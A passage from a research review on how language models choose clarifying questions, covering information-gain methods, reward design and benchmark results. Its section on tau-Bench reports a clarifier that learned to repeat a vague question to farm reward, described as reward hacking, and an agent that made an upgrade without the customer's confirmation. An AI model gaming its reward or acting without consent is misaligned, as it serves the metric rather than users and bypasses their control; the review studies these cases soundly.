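| Full BED-LLM | | 93% | 71% |
| Answer entropy only | Ignores uncertainty that remains once the target is known | 88% | 58% |
| Even split | Also assumes one certain answer per target | 83% | 55% |
| Answer first | Generates the answer before the target and measures entropy over targets | 70% | 42% |
| Model's own pick | The model chooses among the proposed questions | 70% | 39% |
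| Unfiltered beliefs | Uses the model's own list without checking it against earlier answers | 25% | 27% |
| Chain of thought | The model reasons in writing, then asks | 62% | 40% |
| Plain prompting | The model simply asks | 45% | 30% |

The full method had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations. With 100 targets per category, each success rate has a standard error of up to five points, so the method's 93% to 88% lead over answer entropy with GPT-4o could be chance. Its lead across all the combinations is much stronger evidence.

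That comparison is the cleanest test of the theory because the two versions differ only in whether the program subtracts the unpredictability in answers that has nothing to do with the target. They use the same filter, the same way of proposing questions and the same predictions of answers, and they take about the same time to run. The difference in accuracy was largest for celebrities, where GPT-4o scored 86% with the full calculation and 64% without the subtraction. This fits the prediction that the subtraction matters most when the answers to some questions are uncertain. The subtraction may also help indirectly, by steering BED-LLM away from questions on which the questioner and the answerer might disagree, since a disagreement would lead the filter to delete the right person.

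In the "answer first" version, GPT-4o's success on animals fell from 93% to 70%, although the order of generation would make no difference if the probabilities were consistent. Inconsistent probabilities probably explain part of the drop, but entropy is also harder to estimate over thousands of possible names than over a few possible answers.

When the model picked the question itself, it had a list of hypotheses and candidate questions of the same kind, but on average it did no better than chain of thought, which had neither. These models could propose an informative question more reliably than they could recognise one, which counts against the claim that their questions follow from an internal belief. GPT-4o picked better than most, but its 70% on animals was well below the 93% it reached when the program did the arithmetic.

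Filtering and information gain worked much better together, averaging 71%, than either did alone. Without the filter, the calculation did slightly worse on average than plain prompting, because the program chose questions to separate candidates that earlier answers had already ruled out. With the filter but without the calculation, the model chose the question itself and averaged 39%.

This still does not show how much of the improvement over plain prompting comes from filtering alone. The filter affects both the questions and the final guess, whereas with plain prompting the model guesses from its unfiltered beliefs. The missing experiment would keep the questions from plain prompting and filter only the final guess. The unfiltered version may also have lost the steps that keep the list varied and equally weighted, so its low score may not be due to the missing filter alone.

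Plain prompting had less computation than BED-LLM in every comparison. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took 26 minutes with plain prompting, 35 minutes with chain of thought and almost two and a half hours with BED-LLM. Plain prompting might also have done better with some of that extra time, for example if the model had used it to check its guess against the conversation. Hu and colleagues did compare their method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, with one that used about the same number of tokens, a tree search that relied on the model's own ratings of its questions. In the medical tests, Uncertainty of Thoughts succeeded in 92.5% of cases and the tree search in 86.7%. Information gain therefore still had an advantage there, but a much smaller one than BED-LLM's lead over plain prompting.

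BED-LLM predicts answers by prompting the language model for how someone with a given target in mind would reply, without including the conversation so far. When Choudhury and colleagues added the conversation, success fell in 13 of 15 combinations, by up to 14 points. Adding it should have made no difference, since whether a zebra is a mammal, for example, does not depend on earlier questions. A program that gets probabilities from a language model may work better if it gives the model less context.

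### Film preferences and a different answerer

Possible tastes in films are harder to list and compare than animals. Choudhury and colleagues took film ratings from 200 real users and had OpenAI's o3 turn each person's ratings into a paragraph describing their taste. A model then played the user, based on this paragraph, which was hidden from the questioner. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films after each reply. The simulated user rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the paragraph.

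BED-LLM's film recommendations were rated higher than those from plain prompting or answer entropy, but plain prompting was more competitive here than in 20 Questions. Answer entropy did no better than plain prompting. Choudhury and colleagues show how a question can have high answer entropy but be uninformative with the example of asking for a person's favourite ice cream, which is hard to predict but reveals nothing about the films they like.

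BED-LLM uses a model to predict the user's answers, so it has an unfair advantage if the same model plays the user. To check for this, the researchers also paired questioners with answerers from other model families in both the guessing game and the film task. BED-LLM kept its lead, and in the film task its benefit was clearest in these mismatched pairs. This is good evidence that the method does not need an answerer that answers exactly as the questioner predicts. But two language models may still agree with each other more than either agrees with a person, and a language model also did all the rating.

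### Planning beyond the next question

BED-LLM looks only one question ahead, whereas Ling and colleagues' planner (April 2026) simulates 50 possible continuations at each turn before choosing a question. It answers the simulated questions by looking up the attributes of the remaining items, so a longer search needs no extra calls to the language model. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three kinds of shopping and on film recommendation.

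| Method | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 37.1% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| BED-LLM | 55.6% | 51.8% | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| Planner's framework, random choice of question | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Planner's framework, information gain one step ahead | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Planner's framework, several steps without information gain | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
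| Full planner | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Planning accounts for only part of the full planner's lead over BED-LLM. Random choice within the same framework came close to BED-LLM in two of the four tasks. The random version still chose among questions that the language model had written to divide the items, and the program still deleted the items that contradicted each reply. Keeping an accurate list of the remaining items evidently helps a lot, even when the questions are not chosen carefully.

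The comparisons within the framework are more informative. Looking several steps ahead scored 13 to 18 points higher than one-step information gain. That is a larger difference than we would expect if greedy questioning loses little when someone is choosing a film, as argued earlier. Part of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to stop, because the search accounts for the five-turn limit and the penalty for a wrong recommendation.

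Planning without information gain also did better than one-step information gain. That version of the planner rewards only correct recommendations and penalizes mistakes and extra turns, so it comes close to choosing questions by their value of information over several turns. Adding information gain improved it by another 8 to 9 points. The planner simulates only 50 continuations, so it benefits from a measure that identifies promising questions before the search reaches a final recommendation.

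The test suits this kind of planning. The target is always among the 300 candidates, and the prompt for the simulated user contains the option that matches the target. The simulated user therefore rarely has reason to misunderstand a question, be undecided or want something missing from the list.

### People and models at Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a cooperative two-player version of Battleship that separates asking a question from using its answer. The Captain has to find four ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The Spotter sees the whole grid and answers the questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs.

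For the models' games, a program generated possible arrangements of the ships and translated each question into code, which gave the answer for every arrangement. Because the program assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong, a question could provide at most 0.53 bits of information. The researchers could then choose a Captain's questions by information gain, choose its shots by the probability of a hit, or do both. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

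| Captain | Targeting score | Gain per question, in bits | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 0.35 | 8.2 |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | – | 0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.24 | 14.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout, calculated questions | 0.393 | 0.47 | 14.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout, calculated shots | 0.685 | 0.27 | 14.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, both | 0.741 | 0.48 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.47 | 8.0 |
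| GPT-5, both | 0.722 | 0.50 | 7.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain nearly doubled what Llama-4-Scout learned from each one, but raised its score by only 0.026 and GPT-4o's by 0.021. Letting the program choose the shots raised both scores by about 0.3, and better questions then added another 0.056 to Llama's. When the models chose their own shots, they received useful answers and then fired at the wrong squares, so the final score alone would not have shown most of the improvement in their questions.

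People did no better than a program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to contain a ship. Questions were still useful to people, since pairs who asked more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). The program compensated for having no answers by tracking every miss and the ships' possible positions, which people do only roughly. People's questions yielded about two-thirds of the maximum information, and fewer than 3% of them were redundant, compared with 18.5% for Llama-4-Scout.

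Llama-4-Scout reached 0.764 when it also used a rule for deciding whether to ask or shoot. It won 82% of matched comparisons with people and 67% of those with GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Grand and colleagues found similar improvements in the board game Guess Who?, played with 100 characters and eight questions. Calculating both the questions and the guesses raised the success rate from 30.0% to 72.4% for Llama-4-Scout and from 61.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o.

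GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from these algorithms in Battleship. Its own questions were already close to the maximum information gain, and it used the answers well. This is some of the best evidence in these studies for describing capable models as uncertainty reducers, although it covers behaviour in only one game and does not show how GPT-5 chose its questions.

### How far guessing games resemble requests

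20 Questions is a convenient test because it has one correct answer and a clear measure of success. Kobalczyk and colleagues compare it to conversational search, recommendation and medical diagnosis. It resembles these tasks most closely when someone is trying to identify a particular item, such as a film whose title they have forgotten.

A request for help usually starts with much more information than the category "animal" in Twenty Questions, and users will tolerate far fewer than 20 questions. A method that gains a little on each turn has less chance to help in a conversation of two turns. The game also doesn't penalize questions up to the limit, so we can learn little from its results about when an assistant should stop asking. It counts a near miss as a failure, whereas a traveller might be quite satisfied with a flight half an hour later than the ideal one.

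Predicting answers is easier in the game as well. General knowledge is enough to predict whether a zebra has stripes. Predicting how a traveller who wants a direct flight would answer a question about their budget requires knowledge of which preferences tend to go together in real people, and the traveller may not have decided on a budget. Battleship is simpler still, because a short program can generate every legal arrangement of ships. Grand and colleagues point out that in other settings a system may have to learn such a generator.

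The human games suggest what simulated users leave out. About 41% of the questions depended on the earlier game or conversation, or were vague or ambiguous. People answered 92.5% of questions correctly. One Spotter said "yes" when asked whether the orange ship was vertical, although it was horizontal, and the Captain's next shot hit a different ship. Grand and colleagues call this benevolent lying. A program that took the answer literally would have wrongly concluded that the orange ship was vertical.

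The models in the 2024 and 2025 studies have since been superseded, so the absolute scores are out of date. It is less clear whether the advantage of calculating information gain has also shrunk. Kobalczyk and colleagues found smaller gaps with more capable models, and GPT-5 had almost nothing to gain in Battleship. But in 20 Questions with animals, BED-LLM improved GPT-4o by 48 points and the weaker GPT-4o-mini by 44. GPT-5 reasons at length before it replies and GPT-4o does not, and this difference may affect the size of the advantage more than general ability does. Repeating the BED-LLM comparisons with current reasoning models, and giving plain prompting equal computation, would show whether the external calculation is still worthwhile.

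## Training models with information gain as the reward

BED-LLM and similar programs recalculate information gain at every turn. Developers can instead calculate it during training and reward the model for informative questions, so that the trained model writes each question directly. Statisticians call this amortised experimental design, because it spreads the computing time of one long calculation over all later uses.

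### The reward for one exchange

When a simulator plays the user, the experimenter knows the true intent, θ*. After each exchange, the experimenter can check how much more probable the model considers that intent than it did before. For a question q, an answer a and the earlier conversation x, the reward is

R = log P(θ* | x, q, a) − log P(θ* | x)

It is positive if the exchange moved the model towards the truth, zero if it changed nothing, and negative if it misled the model.

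In the first flight example, four users in five wanted the cheapest ticket, and mornings and evenings were equally popular. Suppose the assistant asks about the kind of ticket. If the user wants a direct flight, the answer raises the probability of their true intent from 0.10 to 0.50, a reward of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the user wants the cheapest ticket, the probability rises only from 0.40 to 0.50, a reward of 0.32 bits. Weighting these rewards by how common each kind of user is gives the question's expected information gain, 0.72 bits. On average, therefore, more informative questions receive higher rewards, provided the model's probabilities are consistent. The reward from a single conversation is noisy, though, because the same question can receive about seven times as much reward with one user as with another.

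Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a clarifier, a small model that decides whether a separate customer-service agent needs more information from the user and, if so, writes the question. Their users' goals are short texts, so they calculate the probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

R = (1/L) Σⱼ [log P(gⱼ | x, q, a, g₁…gⱼ₋₁) − log P(gⱼ | x, g₁…gⱼ₋₁)]

Here g₁ to g_L are the tokens of the true goal. Dividing by L keeps the reward from growing with the goal's length. If the clarifier asks nothing, the reward is zero.

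In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers for grey leather ones, using a particular gift card. Before any question, the average log-probability per token is −3.26. If the model asks the customer to confirm the grey pair, the customer says "yes" and the average falls to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If it instead asks for the payment method, the customer gives the card number and the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. This second question raises the typical probability of a token from 3.8% to 7.3%.

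This reward depends on how the goal is worded, and the wording only roughly reflects what matters to the customer. A card number takes many tokens and a shoe size only one or two, although a mistake in either ruins the order. The customer's reply about payment also repeated the colour, material and size of both pairs, so some of the increase may come from repeated words.

A reward for final task success would depend only on what the customer gets, but it arrives at the end of a long conversation and cannot distinguish a bad question from a good one followed by someone else's mistake. Deng and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a cabin upgrade with a limit of $600. The clarifier asked what the limit covered, and the agent then checked the price correctly. But the agent had already made the upgrade without the customer's confirmation, so a success reward would penalise the clarifier's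 question for the agent's error.

Another option is to have a language model judge each question. This gives immediate feedback, but the judge may give high scores to questions that sound sensible but produce nothing useful. A simpler option is to count the details that an answer settles, but this gives the same credit for a detail nearly all users agree on as for one they differ widely on. Information gain avoids these problems but, as in the street-party poster example, it ignores how much each detail matters.

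### Results on τ-Bench

Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent has to use software tools correctly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,676 decision points from retail conversations. At each point the model wrote eight candidate responses, a simulated user answered those that were questions, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The tests used 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks; the training data had no airline tasks. The table shows five agents' success rates, averaged over retail and airline.

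| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained Qwen3-8B as clarifier | Trained 1.7B clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Reported average | 23.6% | 23.0% | 27.3% |

The last column averages 27.0%, so the gain over no clarifier is 3.4 points rather than the reported 3.7. Most of it comes from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 in retail. The average weights airline and retail equally, although there are fewer than half as many airline tasks as retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is 2.6 points, or about four more successes per agent out of 165.

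Differences of this size could easily be due to chance for any one agent. The standard error is about 6.5 points for a success rate of 30% on 50 tasks, and about 4 points for a rate of 24% on 115 tasks. Success rose in all ten combinations of agent and subject, which is better evidence, though in four of them it rose by only one task. The ten results are also not independent, because they share the same tasks and the same clarifier. Deng and colleagues also trained two other small models, and success with the Qwen3-8B agent rose from 14.8% to 17.2% with one and from 15.7% to 19.4% with the other.

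The number of questions changed more clearly. With the Qwen3-8B agent, the 1.7B clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task before training and 1.3 after. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is hundreds of times larger, asked 3.9 as the clarifier and reached a success rate of 18.1%, close to the trained model's 17.8%.

#### Changing the reward

To test the reward itself, the team trained the same model with two alternatives. All of these results are for the Qwen3-8B agent.

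| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Rewarded for information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The judge's reward worked equally well in retail but did not transfer to airlines, where the gap is 9.3 points, or fewer than five tasks.

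The fourth row is harder to interpret. Its reward omits the goal's probability before the question, a term Deng and colleagues consider essential. But their algorithm compares each candidate's reward with the average for the eight candidates written at the same point. All eight share the same earlier probability, so subtracting it doesn't affect the comparison. By their formulas, the two versions should therefore give the same training signal, unless the team scored silence differently. The drop in the average from 17.8% to 12.8% may reflect such a difference or an unlucky training run, so it is weak evidence that measuring the change in belief matters.

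#### Too many questions, and a low ceiling

Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions and made the clarifier ask more often than it otherwise would. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell, most noticeably in the airline tasks. They suggest that extra exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent. When the clarifier decides for itself how often to ask, success is only 17.8%, so if the peak is real, it asks too few questions by default.

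When the simulated user stated the full intent in the first message, the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded in 18.0% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when it received the vague request and no clarification. This 2.6-point difference is an estimate of the most that clarification could achieve, and the trained clarifier recovered almost all of it. Missing details explain few of this agent's failures, because it fails more than four times in five even when it has them all.

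The best result in the test of question limits was above 21%, so the 18.0% is not a true upper limit either. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent performs better when details arrive gradually, but Laban and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments with split instructions. The higher figure may also be partly due to chance, or the extra exchanges may have helped other than by supplying the user's intent, for instance by making the agent recheck its work.

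### Learning to ask "Is there anything else?"

In early training runs, Deng and colleagues used τ-Bench's standard simulated user, which is cooperative and reveals its hidden goal gradually. The clarifier soon settled on repeating one kind of question, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulator responded to each repetition by revealing the next part of the goal, so the clarifier received high rewards.

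Deng and colleagues call this reward hacking, but with this user the question is informative. In the example of eight equally likely flights, "Morning or evening?" gains 1 bit. "Anything else?" also gains 1 bit if the user volunteers one missing detail, and 2 bits if they volunteer two. With the vague question, the clarifier also never asks about something the user has already settled, and it doesn't need to understand the task. The reward includes no penalty for asking a question, so nothing discourages the clarifier from repeating it. A model trained to maximise information gain should learn this strategy.

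The team then switched to the strict simulator, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked". These replies don't depend on what the user wants, so a vague question has zero information gain. The clarifier could earn a reward only by working out what was missing and asking about it, as in the question about the payment method.

Both simulators make assumptions about people. Suppose a traveller responds to "Anything else?" by volunteering two details with probability p, and otherwise says "No, that's all", regardless of which flight they want. The question then gains 2p bits, so it beats "Morning or evening?" whenever p is above one half. Early in a conversation, a helpful person might well volunteer details that often. Travellers also know things the assistant would never think to ask about, such as a meeting the flight must not clash with. An open question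 is a sensible way to find these out, especially when the assistant's list of possible intents may be incomplete.

But people often don't know what the assistant needs. A customer returning shoes may not realise that the shop requires a payment method, and will honestly say there is nothing to add. The assistant can handle this well by first asking about the details the task requires, then asking once whether anything is missing. Training with the strict simulator discourages that last question even when it would help.

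Deng and colleagues went back to the standard, helpful simulator for their tests. They say the generic strategy did not generalise to more complex cases and led to unnatural loops, but they give no success rate for it. We therefore don't know how much worse it would have done in these tests, where the simulated user was the kind it had learned to exploit.

### Other ways to measure the gain

#### Diagram attributes

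In *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025), Sun, Feng and colleagues trained a model called Nous to question people about scientific diagrams they want drawn. The team described each diagram by attributes such as layout, colours and connections. They took the probability of each attribute's values from how often those values appeared in 1,000 published figures, not from the language model. When an answer settles an attribute, the reward is the entropy of that attribute in the counts. An attribute with four equally common values would give a reward of 2 bits, while one with two values, one of them found in 95% of figures, would give 0.29.

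They compared this with a reward that counted the attributes settled. The model trained on counts asked fewer questions than the entropy-trained model (13.6 against 20.3) but gained less information in total (97 bits against 121). Human judges preferred its diagrams in 28% of comparisons and the entropy-trained model's in 68%.

Part of this difference arises because the counting model ended its conversations about seven turns earlier. But the entropy-trained model had already gained 99 bits by its tenth turn, more than the counting model gained in a whole conversation, so it seems to have asked better questions as well as more of them. The ablation would be cleaner if both models had asked the same number of questions.

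Ten people also tried Nous. Starting from scratch, they needed 17.3 turns on average, three fewer than the simulated user, because they tended to reveal several attributes at a time. The sample is small, but it suggests that real users volunteer more information than the strict τ-Bench simulator does.

#### The correct answer

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question when the user's reply makes the correct final answer more probable. Their method, CIGAsk, calculates the probability of that answer with and without the reply in the conversation. Both calculations include the question, so the model gets no credit for hints in its own wording, as it could under the τ-Bench reward. A question gets no reward if the reply doesn't help predict the correct answer, which brings this reward closer to the value of information.

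The main test used questions about financial tables. In one example, the user asked for an operating loss carryforward without naming the year, and the table covered both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", received the same question reworded and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure. As on τ-Bench, the simulated user had instructions to push back on vague questions.

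CIGAsk has a second reward for deciding when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. This reward requires training data with each request labelled as ambiguous or clear. The table shows the results without each part. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

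| Rewards, in addition to one for the final answer | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Both, but the model in training calculates the gain | 0.607 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

Information gain improved the answers but did little to make the model ask questions. Only questions the model asks can earn this reward, and it asked none before this stage of training. With both rewards, it still responded to about a quarter of the clear requests with a question. Only 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous, so about three in five of its questions were probably unnecessary.

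CIGAsk normally takes its probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, saved before this training. In the last row, the model in training scored its own questions instead, and results were worse than without any information-gain reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the score shifting whenever the model changes. The τ-Bench clarifier also scores its own questions, yet it improved, so the problem does not always prevent learning. Each CIGAsk result comes from a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

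#### Agreement among recommendations

In real use, nobody can tell the system which film a user would like best, so *Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a drop in entropy without using the correct answer. Before and after each exchange, the system asks the model five times for a list of five films. If the lists become more alike, the entropy of the recommendations falls and the model earns a reward.

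Unlike the others, this reward can be positive when a model becomes more confident in the wrong intent. Suppose a model considers two intents equally likely, then misreads a reply and becomes 90% sure of the wrong one. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so this reward is +0.53 bits, while a reward based on the true intent would be −2.32. The two rewards are equal on average if the model updates correctly, but the earlier tests of belief updating give little reason to assume it does.

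The method worked about as well as a reward that uses the correct film. Bai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with the entropy reward and, for comparison, with the reward from a system called CollabLLM. CollabLLM's reward combines correct recommendations with a judge's rating of interactivity. On the larger of two data sets, the model recommended the right film in 32.8% of simulated conversations with the better version of the entropy reward and in 30.0% with CollabLLM's, a difference of about 29 conversations out of 1,036. On the smaller set, the figures were 27.9% and 26.6%, a difference of about one conversation out of 99.

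A judge can also miss differences in how informative replies are. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the judge gave similar scores, 0.9 and 0.8, to two replies to the same request for a comedy, but one reply reduced entropy by 1.73 bits and the other by 0.73. They note that suggesting a few films and asking for the user's opinion can be as informative as asking directly about taste.

### Is asking good questions a general skill?

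If training teaches a model to reduce uncertainty in general, the model should also ask better questions in tasks it wasn't trained on. Two recent studies tested this and reached different conclusions.

#### From 20 Questions to patients

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to reason in writing and then ask a question in 20 Questions. During training, GPT-5 estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each of 200 animals. The program used these estimates to calculate the question's expected information gain, which served as the reward. This reward does not depend on which answer one user happens to give. The trained model identified 43.3% of animals, compared with 34.0% when the reward was based on the actual answer in a single game.

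The training also helped with plants, celebrities and countries. A version trained without written reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants. BED-LLM, running on the same small model, took 61 times as long per game as the trained model and identified fewer targets. The trained model had an advantage in that comparison because it had learned from GPT-5's knowledge of animals, while BED-LLM relied on the small model's own knowledge.

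Rewarding the model for two questions at a time can also teach it to ask a first question that makes the second more useful, which the greedy asker in the backup-drive example failed to do. In an artificial diagnosis task, one test gives no information about the disease but shows which other tests are useful. A model rewarded for two steps learned to run that test first and identified 75.0% of diseases after five tests, compared with 30.2% for a model rewarded for one step. In ordinary 20 Questions, planning ahead made very little difference.

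The choice of training examples limited what the model learned. When all the training animals were mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earned no reward, and the model later identified only 16.7% of a mixed set of animals. A model trained on 100 varied animals identified 41.3%, and it also did better on mammals than the model trained only on them.

The clinical test used MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient. The trained and untrained models each asked five questions, and GPT-5 then chose a diagnosis based on the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training data. These gains are four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of 2 to 4 percentage points.

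For this test, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on 20 Questions about diseases rather than animals. They took the disease names from MediQ's own answer options, but excluded dermatology cases whose correct diagnosis was in the training set. The result is evidence that practice in a medical guessing game helps with medical interviews. It does not show whether practice with animals would also help, or how much of the gain came from extra practice with diseases rather than from the information-gain reward.

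#### From one puzzle to another

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by imitation instead of with a reward. They wrote an ordinary program that keeps an explicit belief and chooses questions by expected information gain, then trained the model to reproduce the program's questions and, in most versions, its written beliefs. The three tasks were finding the logic gates in hidden circuits, learning a simulated user's taste in films, and guessing a secret word from feedback on its letters.

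The model learned each puzzle well. It solved 93% of the circuit problems, up from none, and needed 3.4 attempts to find a word instead of 32. The team then trained it on two puzzles and tested it on the third:

| Puzzle left out of training | Untrained model | Trained on the other two | Trained on this puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all solved | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Films: best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
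| Words: attempts needed | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

Training on the other puzzles did not clearly improve success. On circuits, the model's questions became worse, giving enough information to identify the circuits in 5% of cases, down from 46%. Li and colleagues also trained models to rank eight possible questions by information gain. None met the team's preset standard for transfer to an unfamiliar puzzle. One had apparently carried over a habit, learned on the other two puzzles, that did not suit circuits.

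#### What could explain the difference

The tasks in the first study are much more alike. Animals, plants and diseases all have names and familiar properties, and the model asks about all of them in ordinary language. A model that has learned to think of several candidates and look for a property that divides them can use its existing knowledge to do the same with new ones. Choosing a word, a pair of films or an input for a circuit requires different calculations each time, and general knowledge helps little with them.

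The training method may also matter. Kriz and colleagues rewarded any reasoning that led to an informative question, whereas Li and colleagues had the model copy a fixed format for each puzzle. A model that copies may learn the steps of a particular calculation without learning the reason for them. The ranking test is some evidence against this explanation, because the models learned directly which questions were more informative, and what they learned still did not transfer.

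A third difference is that GPT-5 made the diagnoses in the clinical test, so the trained model only had to ask questions. In the puzzles, the model also had to work out the solution from the answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the questions did not improve on the unfamiliar puzzles either. The two studies also used different base models, and each had only one training run per condition.

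The τ-Bench results fit the idea that similarity between tasks matters. The clarifier trained on retail conversations helped with airline tasks, which have different tools and rules but the same kinds of customer and missing detail. To test whether similarity or training method explains such gains, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the animal game alone, one by reward and one by imitation, and then test both on plants, patients and circuits. If similarity explains the gains, both copies should improve most on plants and least on circuits. If the training method explains them, the copy trained by reward should do better on all three.

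## Separating asking from guessing and from using the answer

Final accuracy depends on three abilities: guessing from what the user has already stated, obtaining what is missing, and using it. Let S be the share of conversations in which a model obtains enough information, u the share of those it then answers correctly, and g the share of the remaining conversations in which it guesses right. Then

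accuracy = S·u + (1 − S)·g

Very different models can get the same score. Suppose two models always answer correctly once they have enough information. The first gets enough in 40% of conversations and guesses right in two-thirds of the rest. The second gets enough in 60% and guesses right in half of the rest. Both score 80%, but the second is much better at asking.

Guessing accounts for much of the score on *MediQ* (2024), the medical benchmark that Kriz and colleagues used to test their trained question-asker. The benchmark gives a model little more than the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and lets it ask for the rest. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B only this initial information and made it pick a multiple-choice answer without asking anything. It scored 58%, 60% and 69% on three sets of questions. With the full patient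 record, it scored 86%, 88% and 91%. Even perfect questioning could therefore add only 22 to 28 points for this model, and a model whose questions were useless could still score more than 60%.

### A test that checks what the model has found out

Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a collection of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and the game 20 Questions. Their main measure, final sufficiency, is whether the information the model gathers determines the right answer, even if the model then answers incorrectly.

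They explain the construction with an animal that can swim and could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask about three traits:

| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Some species | No |
| Dolphin | No | No | No |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No |

A set of questions is sufficient if every possible combination of answers leaves only one animal. No two of these questions are sufficient, but all three together are, so the smallest sufficient set has size k = 3. A particular animal may take fewer questions. For example, an animal with gills must be the shark. Only the turtle takes all three questions. Huang and colleagues write that the penguin takes all three, but feathers alone would identify it.

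k is the number of questions in a fixed list, so a model that adapts its questions to earlier answers may need fewer. If the model could also ask whether the animal is warm-blooded, the smallest sufficient list would still have three questions, but a model that adapts would need only two. It would ask that question first, then ask about feathers if the animal is warm-blooded and about gills if it isn't.

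The team tests each problem with different hidden answers but the same starting information, so a model cannot succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. In the logic problems, the target statement is true in one version and false in the other, so guessing gets half of them right. In the logic, mathematics and gene regulation problems, the model asks about named variables and an ordinary program replies, which avoids vague questions and unreliable simulated users. The program answers truthfully but, when it has a choice of replies, gives the one that reveals least.

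These problems are missing a fact about the case. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about what the user means. The results are therefore direct evidence about whether models can find and fill gaps, but only indirect evidence about whether they track a user's intent.

### Noticing a gap without knowing its size

Models almost always detected that something was missing. When asked how many more facts a logic problem required, they answered "none" only 0.6% of the time. But their counts tended to be too low. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, models on average underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

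Models also had trouble naming the missing facts. When they could list up to four, no model exceeded 0.4 in exact-set accuracy at k = 2, or 0.2 at k = 3. Telling them the true k helped only modestly. This measure is strict, because naming both missing facts plus an unnecessary one counts as wrong. Most of the logic problems also have several smallest sufficient sets, so the team chose one as the correct answer and barred questions that would have used the others. But a more lenient measure gives a similar result. At k = 2, GPT-5's lists contained only about half of the necessary facts.

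When GPT-5 could ask one question at a time, it obtained enough information in 97.5% of the problems with two missing facts. It asked 3.9 questions on average, almost twice the minimum needed. GPT-5 therefore does not need to know all the necessary questions in advance, since each answer can help it find the next one. Spreading the same number of questions over several turns also often worked better than asking them together.

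For 12 of 14 models, a poor first question did little harm. Conversations in which only the second question asked about a necessary fact reached sufficiency nearly as often as those in which the first did, within five percentage points. At k = 3, models that asked more questions tended to do better (a correlation of 0.66), while the share of useful questions in the first three turns was unrelated to success. This comparison across 14 models suggests that continuing to ask questions matters more in these problems than choosing the single best next one, though it does not prove that asking more questions causes success.

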